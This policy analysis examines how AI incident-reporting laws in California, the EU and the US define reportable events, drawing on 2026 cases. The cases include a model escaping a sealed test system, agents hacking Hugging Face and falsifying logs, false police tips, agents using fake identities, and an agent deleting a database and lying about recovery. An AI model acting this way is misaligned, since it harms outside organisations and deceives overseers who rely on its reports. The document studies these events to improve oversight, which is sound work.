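All these signs appear after something has gone wrong, but capability tests can give an earlier warning. After an early Mythos model got out of a sealed-off system in the April test, anyone could have checked California's definition and found that it would cover the same act outside a test only if somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 covers only models above its computing threshold, so a worm built on smaller models would be out of scope.

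### Why zero reports is ambiguous

An agency may receive no reports because no incidents occurred, because events fell outside the definition, because developers missed them or noticed them but did not report them, or because the organisations involved had no duty to report.

The 2026 cases show that developers miss events. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Even an honest company with a perfect definition could not have reported the tip before detecting it. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

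A little arithmetic shows how weak silence is as evidence. Suppose that ten events that ought to count happen in a year. Developers notice 50% of such events, the definition covers 40% of those they notice, and developers report 80% of the ones it covers. Each event then has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of producing a report. If the events are independent, the chance of no reports at all is:

(1 − 0.16)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.17

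About one such year in six would produce no reports. If the definition covered everything developers noticed, each event's chance of being reported would rise to 40%, and the chance of a year without reports would fall to 0.6%. If the definition covered nothing, no year would produce reports. These percentages are invented, but an agency that doesn't know the real ones can't tell these situations apart.

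It would help if AI developers filed nil returns, which are regular reports made even when there are no incidents. Health agencies that track polio ask hospitals for these so that they can tell "no cases" from "no answer". An AI developer could state each quarter how many agent logs it had searched, how many odd events it had examined and why it had rejected them. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 logs found three incidents, or roughly two per 100,000 logs, and a rate like this is far more informative than the absence of reports. SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers could send nil returns with these summaries, though making this compulsory would probably take legislation.

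### Conditions for opening a review

Signs that a definition needs revision are easy to explain away one at a time, so it is better to decide in advance which conditions will trigger a review. The table lists one possible set of conditions, applied to California's definition.

| Sign | Condition for opening a review | California by the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected reports | Two serious events in a year fail on the same clause | Met on 30 July, when Anthropic's disclosure followed OpenAI's and no injury was known in either case |
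| "Other" category | "Other" exceeds 10% of at least 50 records | Not measurable, because the definition is a closed list |
| Outside discovery | A victim, journalist or researcher makes a serious event public before the developer reports it | Met by 21 July, when OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |
| Silence | No reports for two quarters, during or after which a serious event becomes public | Only Cal OES could check |
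| Capability test | A published test shows behaviour that would be serious outside the test and that the definition would miss | Met in April |

Only the capability condition would have triggered a review before the Hugging Face intrusion. It would also produce the most false alarms, because researchers regularly publish worrying results that never lead to an event. That seems tolerable, since a review that ends with no change takes only staff time.

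Outsiders cannot yet check the condition on silence. Cal OES's first summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but an agency that expects only a handful of reports should set them low. Anyone writing such conditions in late 2026 knows what happened in July, so the conditions' good fit to that summer is weak evidence that they would work next time. They are useful mainly because they take the decision to start away from officials who may be busy defending the existing law. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to finish its own evaluation of the thresholds by a certain date or to publish an answer.

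### Who can change a definition, and how fast

Reviewers can recommend new wording, but someone else often has to adopt it. The ways of adopting it differ widely in speed, and the fastest have the least legal force.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Speed | Effect on the legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California statute | Legislature and governor | Usually takes effect on 1 January after it passes | Changes it |
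| EU regulation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | About eight months for the Digital Omnibus, over three years for the AI Act | Changes it |
| Delegated rule | An agency with power from the legislature | No agency in California or the EU has this power over the incident definition | Would change it |
| Official guidance | The authority that issues it | About three months from the Hugging Face intrusion to new US federal practices | Interprets or supplements it |
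| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts and the AI Office | About nine months for the first version | Adds commitments for signatories |
| Company policy | The company | About eight weeks from OpenAI's July disclosure to its new framework | None by itself |
| Database rules | The editors | Whenever they choose | None |

OpenAI published its framework for reporting "AI misalignment" in mid-September, together with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A company can weaken such a policy as quickly as it adopted it, but California's SB 53 could give the policy some force. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and it penalises them for failing to comply with their own framework. If a company put a broader reporting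 promise in its framework, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. The company could still remove it later, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

### California: the annual review leaves out the incident definition

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update three definitions in SB 53: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code lists these three terms, as do the department's page about the review and the state's register in *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes the duty as a requirement to revisit the law every year,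 which is much broader than the enacted text.

The list does not include "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", a term on which two of the incident definition's four parts depend. The review can therefore address which models the reporting duty covers, but the department does not have to consider whether the duty covers the right events. It can still comment on that question, and its consultation form had a box for optional input. But the department considered only responses submitted through the form before 1 June 2026, more than five weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion began.

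An earlier draft, from July 2025, would have given the state more power, though not over the incident definition. It would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). If the Attorney General found that developers with less money, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would also have had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly. It could not have brought those developers under the law by itself.

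By September, legislators had replaced the rule-making power with the department's annual report. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Another listed change narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm.

The July wording counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was injured. It also counted loss of control that damaged property, and deception of the developer even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. It would probably have covered at least the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case, unless the exclusion for evaluations applied. Legislators who want to revise the definition could start from this older text, but they would have to pass it again.

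Cal OES does have one rule-making power over incident reporting. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead of the state's reporting rules. After that, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable in this way, but only against developers that opt in, and a developer that found the federal definition too broad could stay under the state's.

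Legislators who amend the definition would also have to update the separate whistleblower version in the Labor Code. If California alone changed its definition, it would no longer be similar to those in the laws of New York and Illinois.

### What California did after July

In practice, events prompted the revision. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a duty to disclose hacks by agents. The Next Web reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The request came in the last days of the legislative session and did not lead to a new definition before it ended.

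*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered agencies to draft new safety rules in response to alarm over the incidents. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, called for "expanded safety incident reporting" alongside much larger proposals such as emergency shutdown powers, according to *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026). That phrase could mean a wider definition, a shorter deadline or more detail in each report. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

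California lawmakers introduced a package of bills on 7 December. The summary in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, but does not mention the incident definition. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power the largest laboratories can devote to self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the act would also require monthly safety reports and let Cal OES adjust the limits every quarter.

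In 2025 legislators declined to let an agency update the scope of SB 53 by regulation. Some now propose to let the office that receives incident reports change a legal limit related to computing power every quarter. Giving the office a similar power over incident criteria would take little extra drafting, but nobody appears to have proposed it.

### The European Union: guidance can interpret but not amend

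The EU AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), and only new legislation can change that definition. The Commission can amend some of the Act's provisions by delegated act, a faster procedure in which the Parliament and Council can object but do not negotiate a new text. Article 97 lists those provisions, which include the criteria for high-risk systems and the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, but nothing in Article 3.

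The Act's annual review has much the same gap as California's. Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices, but the incident definition is in neither. A general evaluation of the whole Act is due by August 2029. The Commission may propose an amendment sooner, and one amendment, the Digital Omnibus, passed in about eight months. But the Omnibus faced an approaching deadline, and a proposal to change the incident definition could take much longer.

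Guidance is easier to change than the Act's definition. Article 73 requires the Commission to issue guidance on serious incident reporting and to assess it regularly. The Commission can use this guidance to explain what "serious harm to property" means for a hacked server and can add new examples after each breakout. It cannot use guidance to add a fifth outcome to the four in the Act's definition or to classify near misses as serious incidents. A company could challenge an interpretation that went beyond the Act's text, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

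The Code of Practice can go further than guidance because signatories agree to it. The AI Office can encourage and help organise a revision, and signatories to a new version could commit to reporting events outside the four outcomes. Such a commitment would not alter the Act, and a company could decline to sign. The Commission can give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, but it cannot use that power to rewrite Article 3.

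An outdated definition harms EU statistics more than EU investigations. The AI Office can request information from a model's provider to check compliance with the Act even if the provider has not filed an incident report, and it sent such requests in August. But events discovered through these requests will not appear in a count of serious incidents.

### The US federal process

The White House acted faster than either of them, but without a statute. Hoefer reports that in early October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose any incident with their models immediately and promptly repair the damage. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) A few days later the force held its first formal meeting and assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a channel for laboratories to report breaches,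 hacks and similar events to the federal government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) gives the force's timetable as 120 days.

The demand uses the word "must", but the force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. A company that ignores the demand may lose goodwill or government business, but it breaks no reporting law.

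The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator has imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The incident may occur in development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. The document also defines a near miss.

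On the public evidence, the definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Hoefer thinks the visa applications also look much like a control incident. But actions that an attacker directs, for example through hidden instructions in a web page, do not count as uninstructed. The task force is looking at a broader range of events, including jailbreaks, in which people use prompts to get around a model's safeguards. A company could therefore face two federal notions of an incident, written for different purposes, before Michael's channel opens.

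This exclusion also makes it doubtful that Cal OES could designate the October practices under SB 53. California's definition covers a death caused by people who steal a model's weights and a catastrophe caused by people who misuse a model, even if no agent did anything uninstructed. The federal definition covers more misbehavior by agents but less misuse by people, so it is not clearly "substantially equivalent" to California's or stricter.

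NIST, NSA and CISA label the document version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to change the details. They leave a shared severity scoring system to future work and tell each organisation to set its own criteria for now, so two companies could grade the same event differently. The agencies can correct such problems by issuing a version 1.1, without a vote in Congress.

More deliberate federal work takes longer. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). It still lists updating its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents as future work. Most of the breakouts had happened before the findings appeared, so the consultation, though broad, missed the year's most useful evidence.

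### Scheduled or event-driven revision

A fixed schedule makes an agency review its definition even when nothing has been in the news, which is when slow changes in detection or in the mix of systems are likely to go unnoticed. Companies also know when the rules may change. But a fixed schedule can delay revisions. Suppose SB 53 had put "critical safety incident" on the Department of Technology's list, and the department kept the same calendar each year. Unless staff took up the July intrusion on their own initiative, the intrusion would have missed the 2026 consultation and entered the round that ends with a report on 1 January 2028. A bill passed that year would usually take effect on 1 January 2029, about two and a half years after the intrusion.

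If the Legislature instead passes an ordinary bill in 2027 in response to the events, it would usually take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house, could take effect at once. This is still slow, since a laboratory can replace a model in a few weeks or months, but it saves a year or more.

A definition revised in response to an event tends to fit that event too narrowly. OpenAI's request in August described a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That closely matches the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would leave out the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications, neither of which involved breaking in. Because OpenAI's own agents had caused the intrusion, the company knew the facts better than anyone else, but it also had an obvious interest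 in what counted as serious. A review should therefore test new wording on older and different cases as well as the one that prompted it.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the wider problem as an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. A narrow incident definition is therefore especially harmful, because it holds back the evidence legislators would need to widen it.

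The case for revising definitions slowly is strongest where penalties apply. A developer that faces a civil penalty needs to know which definition was in force on the day it discovered an event, and it cannot train staff on wording that changes every month. These are reasons for setting clear start dates and not penalising earlier conduct. The case against quick changes is much weaker for voluntary guidance, where a mistake creates some unnecessary paperwork.

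After a review condition is met, an agency could publish interim guidance within weeks, invite voluntary reports under it, and use those reports to draft the binding text. A legislature that wanted binding changes sooner could let the agency add event categories by regulation, within statutory limits. Opponents of the 2025 bill would have reason to worry that this power would grow, so the statute could make these additions lapse unless legislators confirmed them. California's emergency regulations offer a precedent, since they generally expire after 180 days unless the agency renews them or completes the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

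## What should trigger a report: harm, a near miss or the behaviour itself

The biggest choice in rewriting an incident definition is what should require a developer to report. The trigger can be actual harm, a near miss, or the model's behaviour, regardless of its outcome. California's legislators moved towards a harm trigger while drafting SB 53, and the 2026 breakouts have reopened the debate.

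### Waiting for harm

A harm trigger might read:

> A developer must report any event in which its model causes, or materially contributes to, a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million in property damage.

A trigger based on harm works however the harm comes about, so the drafters do not have to foresee what models will do. Victims usually notice harm, so reports depend less on the developer's own logs. Reporting also takes little work, because few events qualify. But this trigger gives no warning before the first disaster of a given kind.

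The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes a good case for narrow triggers. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It argues that a broad reporting duty would make serious reports harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague terms differently, so nobody could compare their figures. It would have companies share most near misses voluntarily. It also argues that companies might stop sharing early warnings with one another if the law made every warning reportable.

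That last worry is plausible, but voluntary sharing has a mixed record. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange safety information, and the Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements. But Anthropic searched its old test logs only after OpenAI's public announcement in July 2026. The members also have an interest in a narrow reporting duty, since it would apply to them.

Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident. That is sensible for incidents such as a criminal stealing an employee's password, where an AI safety office has little to add. In the Hugging Face case, however, the models themselves attacked another company. A definition based on what the model did can separate the two situations.

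### How legislators narrowed SB 53

Two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from 16 July and 11 September 2025, show how the trigger changed. The July column below includes amendments the bill's author had agreed to.

| Clause | July 2025 | September 2025 (as enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
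| Catastrophic risk | Harm once the risk becomes real | Same |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any use of deceptive techniques to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Capability | A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Removed |

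The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes some categories as narrowed to incidents that "actually result in harm". This is accurate for the clause on model weights. The loss-of-control clause already required harm, and the amendment removed one of the kinds of harm that counted. The deception clause still does not require harm.

In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and concentrate on "actual risks and harms". It also argued that a developer cannot report what happens in systems that other companies build on its model. Another opponent objected that companies might be investigated for what a model could enable instead of what it had done. The committee did not match each amendment to an objection, so which argument persuaded the bill's author is unclear.

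The bill left "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" undefined, so it was fair to call those terms vague, but that complaint was much weaker for the clause on stolen weights. That clause requires a report only if someone is injured, which makes it nearly useless for early warning. A thief may take months to use a stolen model, and the developer may never learn who was hurt.

The capability clause had a different problem, because reaching a safety threshold is not an incident in the ordinary sense. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI's Astra model reached a critical safety threshold less than a month after the Hugging Face disclosure. OpenAI said Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on it. Under the July text, the company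 would probably have had to tell the state. Developers that set their thresholds high would also have had less to report. A separate duty to disclose dangerous capabilities would keep capability reports out of the incident count.

A bill in Congress would undo much of the narrowing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's four clauses almost word for word, but drops the injury requirement from the clauses on model weights and loss of control. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. The bill's text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI accepted responsibility, so the sponsors probably settled the wording before they knew whose agents were involved. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

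### Adding near misses

A drafter could extend the harm trigger with one more sentence:

> A developer must also report any event that would probably have caused such harm if luck or someone outside the developer had not prevented it.

GovAI recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, including events during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for this rests largely on older industries, where fatal failures had often happened before without causing harm.

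In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots and controllers report to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

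Experience in Danish air traffic control suggests that protecting people who report matters as well as legally requiring them to report. Controllers there had risked punishment for reporting their own mistakes. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment, and the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of that rise surely came from controllers reporting more of their mistakes rather than making more, so nobody can use the counts to tell whether flying became safer.

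A report is of little use if its lesson doesn't reach the people who need it, as an example from nuclear power shows. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The regulator and the manufacturer both knew about the event, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, where a similar sequence melted about half the core 18 months later. GovAI's proposal would therefore also require independent investigation of sufficiently serious near misses and the sharing of lessons across the industry.

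These cases support collecting reports of near misses, but they do not settle whether the law should require them, because the American aviation system is voluntary and the Danish one is compulsory. Both systems depend on thousands of individuals who witness events and gain protection by reporting them. In AI, a handful of companies hold most of the evidence, so one company's silence could hide much of what happens.

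A near-miss clause also has the weaknesses of the harm list it refers to. If California added near misses but kept its present list of harms, the Hugging Face intrusion might still not count, because nothing public suggests that the July agents nearly killed anyone or came close to causing $1 billion in damage. To cover it, the list would have to include something like a serious breach of another organisation's systems.

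Drafters must then decide how close to harm an event must come to count as a near miss. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, covers certain dangerous events that were reasonably likely but failed to happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to" the developer's safeguards. This excludes the many cases in which a safeguard worked. But the word "only" means a developer could argue that an event is exempt if its safeguards played any part in preventing it. OpenAI's security team and Hugging Face's both noticed the July activity, so OpenAI could claim that its own monitoring had helped.

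*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, but its regime covers AI systems only after deployment. It would therefore leave out most of the 2026 tests in which agents reached real organisations.

### Listing the behaviour itself

A behaviour trigger does not depend on harm, whether actual or narrowly avoided:

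> A developer must report any event in which its model, without authorisation, enters another party's system, copies its own weights, or disables or misleads the people or tools that monitor it, whatever the outcome.

Each of these terms needs its own criteria, but the design lets investigators learn about an agent that evades monitoring while the consequences are still small, and nobody has to estimate how much worse they might have been.

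Moran's bill would make a model's behaviour itself a trigger. A developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. Other clauses cover several dangerous capabilities and attempts by a model to exfiltrate its weights.

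The bill is dated 23 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so its drafters could not have written it to fit that case. It would still appear to cover both the intrusion and the falsified logs, unless its exemption for tests applied. This is better evidence for a behaviour trigger than a proposal that was written after the attack and fits it well.

The wording fits other cases less well. Anthropic's models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, so it is debatable whether they were "attempting" to gain unauthorised access. The false visa applications went through a public website, so they would probably not count. Any list of behaviours will have gaps like these, as OSHA's list of reactive chemicals did. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce add events by regulation, which California's law does not allow.

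OpenAI's August proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, is a much narrower version. It covers only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. In its favour, it covers unreleased models, requires no injury and would produce few false alarms. Because of the word "could", it would also cover some failed attempts.

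But the conduct has to threaten both security and confidentiality. An agent that wiped another company's servers without reading anything might not qualify, and neither would one that falsified its logs or copied its own weights without touching anyone else's system. The request is also for monitoring, which a company can do without telling the state what it finds.

Monitoring matters more under a behaviour trigger than under the other designs, because an agent that quietly alters a log inside its developer's network leaves no injured outsider who might complain. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed research. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. That is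 a small concern while the law covers only models above California's computing threshold, because legislators expected those models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. It would become a serious concern if legislators extended the duty to much smaller models.

### Volume, secrecy and the incentive not to look

The main practical objection to a behaviour trigger is that it would produce too many reports. Coding agents routinely try another route when they are refused permission, and a strict reader could call that getting around a safeguard. If METR's 7% rate of falsified logs held across all 1,300 transcripts from the July episode, and each falsified log needed its own report, that episode alone would have produced about 90 reports.

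A counting rule would solve part of this problem by treating actions that share a cause and a test as one incident. A condition on effects would solve more of it by requiring prompt reports only when the model reached something outside its permitted environment or interfered with monitoring. Vague wording can also lead to under-reporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, mostly because staff did not think the rest were reportable.

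Trade secrets are easier to deal with, and the risk of exposing sensitive information is not a strong reason to count fewer events. Opponents of SB 53 warned that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the reports that companies sent to the state. The law already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers a confidential channel for submitting them. Moran's bill would add that filing a report does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. A government database can still leak, so a first report should describe what happened without giving a working method of attack.

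A harder problem is that a company has to report only what it finds. If the duty begins when a developer "knows" of an event, it can reward developers for keeping few logs and rarely reading them. GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must preserve and trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends safe harbours. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

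Under the safe harbour in Moran's bill, nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill would make exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty itself, for responding to a risk and for liability that someone can prove from independent information.

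This is far more generous than the protection that American pilots receive, which doesn't cover accidents or crimes. If ten reports showed that one kind of test was unsafe, a state might be unable to use them to restrict the companies that ran it. A narrower safe harbour could waive penalties for honest errors in an early report while leaving regulators free to act on what they learned.

### Exempting tests without exempting their effects

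Developers provoke bad behaviour in models to find it before customers do. A tester may instruct a model to deceive its operators, or leave a password in a file to tempt it, and run the test thousands of times. If companies had to report every time a test produced bad behaviour, the statistics would mostly measure how much companies test, and a company could improve its record by testing less. Any rule that makes the behaviour itself reportable therefore needs some exemption for tests.

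SB 53 exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Moran's bill exempts behaviour only if it comes solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour is not "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". The last condition is awkward because developers run such tests to learn how a model might behave in use. A strict reading would leave almost nothing exempt, while a loose reading would let a developer dismiss most results as artificial.

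Neither text asks the simpler question of whether the effects stayed inside the test. OpenAI's benchmark was designed to elicit hacking, so the company could argue that Moran's exemption covered the hacking of Hugging Face, at least in part. An exemption that avoided this might read:

> Behaviour in an evaluation is exempt from reporting only if the developer recorded beforehand the behaviour the evaluation was designed to elicit, the model did nothing materially different, and the behaviour had no unauthorised effect on any person, system or data outside the test.

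The Hugging Face intrusion would fail this test because it affected an outside company. Anthropic's three cases would fail for the same reason, even though an outside evaluator had left the connection open. The falsified logs would count because nobody had tried to elicit them, so the state would not have to decide whether log tampering is a form of hacking.

The April test of Anthropic's Mythos model would be partly exempt from reporting. The test was meant to see whether the model could escape, but according to KQED the model then built a multistep route to the wider internet, which was probably not part of the test.

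The word "unauthorised" is there because tests often have permitted links to the outside, such as the service through which OpenAI's agents could download public software packages, and ordinary downloads should not end the exemption. Developers might try to record "any misbehaviour" as the object of every test, so guidance would have to require something more specific. Keeping the record would take very little extra work, since a competent tester already writes down what a test is for.

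### Reporting at two levels

Legislators can make some reports compulsory and others voluntary. The working group that advised California before SB 53 recommended compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures.

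Under that division, developers would not have had to report most of the 2026 breakouts. A better division would make both levels compulsory but require much less of developers at the lower level. Developers would report promptly if a model caused serious harm, entered an outside system without authorisation, copied its weights out of the developer's control or interfered with monitoring outside an exempt test. Governments must similarly always report a few diseases to the World Health Organization. Developers would record other near misses and contained misbehaviour in a confidential quarterly summary, with counts and a few representative cases.

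If serious harm stays in the upper level, that level also covers dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to list. The quarterly summaries would show which minor events were becoming common, without a separate investigation of each one. The state would still need staff who could understand the summaries and a way to pass warnings to other developers. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what happens when others use them, so the duty to report those events would have to fall on whoever runs the agent.

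## Writing criteria for autonomy, deception and self-exfiltration

A law that makes a model's behaviour reportable has to describe that behaviour precisely enough that two officials working independently would classify the same event the same way. "Loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" are too loose. Drafters have to define each term by facts that someone can look up, such as what the agent had permission to do, what it did and what it then reported.

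### Why "loss of control" is hard to apply

The EU's Code of Practice describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". The Loss of Control Playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows that a real case can meet one definition and not the other. In 2025 an AI coding agent wiped a live database despite instructions to change nothing. The event arguably fits the code's wording, because nobody had directed the agent reliably, but it does not fit the report's, because people easily regained control.

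The Playbook sorts events into three grades. A "Deviation" does limited damage and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues class the database deletion as a Deviation, which they do not count as loss of control. On the public evidence, all the 2026 breakouts would be Deviations too.

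The case for that line is fairly weak. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate in dollars, all of them above the threshold. But people who write scenarios about future AI mostly write about disasters, so the lack of small ones is little evidence of where a reporting duty should begin. The researchers also used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, which is how hard an event is to stop. An agent that nobody could shut down but had so far done little damage would score low on both. They acknowledge that their boundaries are rough and that some Deviations may be early signs of something worse.

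Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) start from those early signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They list seven *indicators*, or behaviours to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. An *indication* is documented evidence that one of these behaviours has happened. They treat the database deletion as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming, because the agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data.

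They also propose warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has fundamentally failed). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied these levels to three of the summer's incidents, including one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the person whose approval the code needed.

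The think tank found three indicators in the AISI case but rated all three incidents Level 2, although its scale lists "convergence of three or more indicators in a single case" under Level 4. The scale separates its conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so readers could disagree about whether one condition is enough or several must hold together. Writing "any one of" or "all of" would have prevented this ambiguity. The levels also depend on whether behaviour appears in research or in production, but these incidents were tests that reached real systems. The rule would be clearer if it were based on where the effects occurred.

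*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) attributes incidents to system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the task and tools, and "cognitive errors" in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. It uses "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in behaviour, without implying a human-like mental state. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by contrast, separates accidental events from adversarial ones, in which a system "intentionally seeks to undermine human control". It recommends different responses to each, so responders would have to determine what the model intended before choosing a response.

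| Framework | What it sorts | The 2025 database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Outcomes, by severity and persistence | A Deviation, so not loss of control |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Warning signs | Evidence of three indicators |
| Ezell and colleagues | Causes of harmful events | Probably an incident, if lost data is harm to property |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | Adversarial and accidental events | Depends on the agent's intent |

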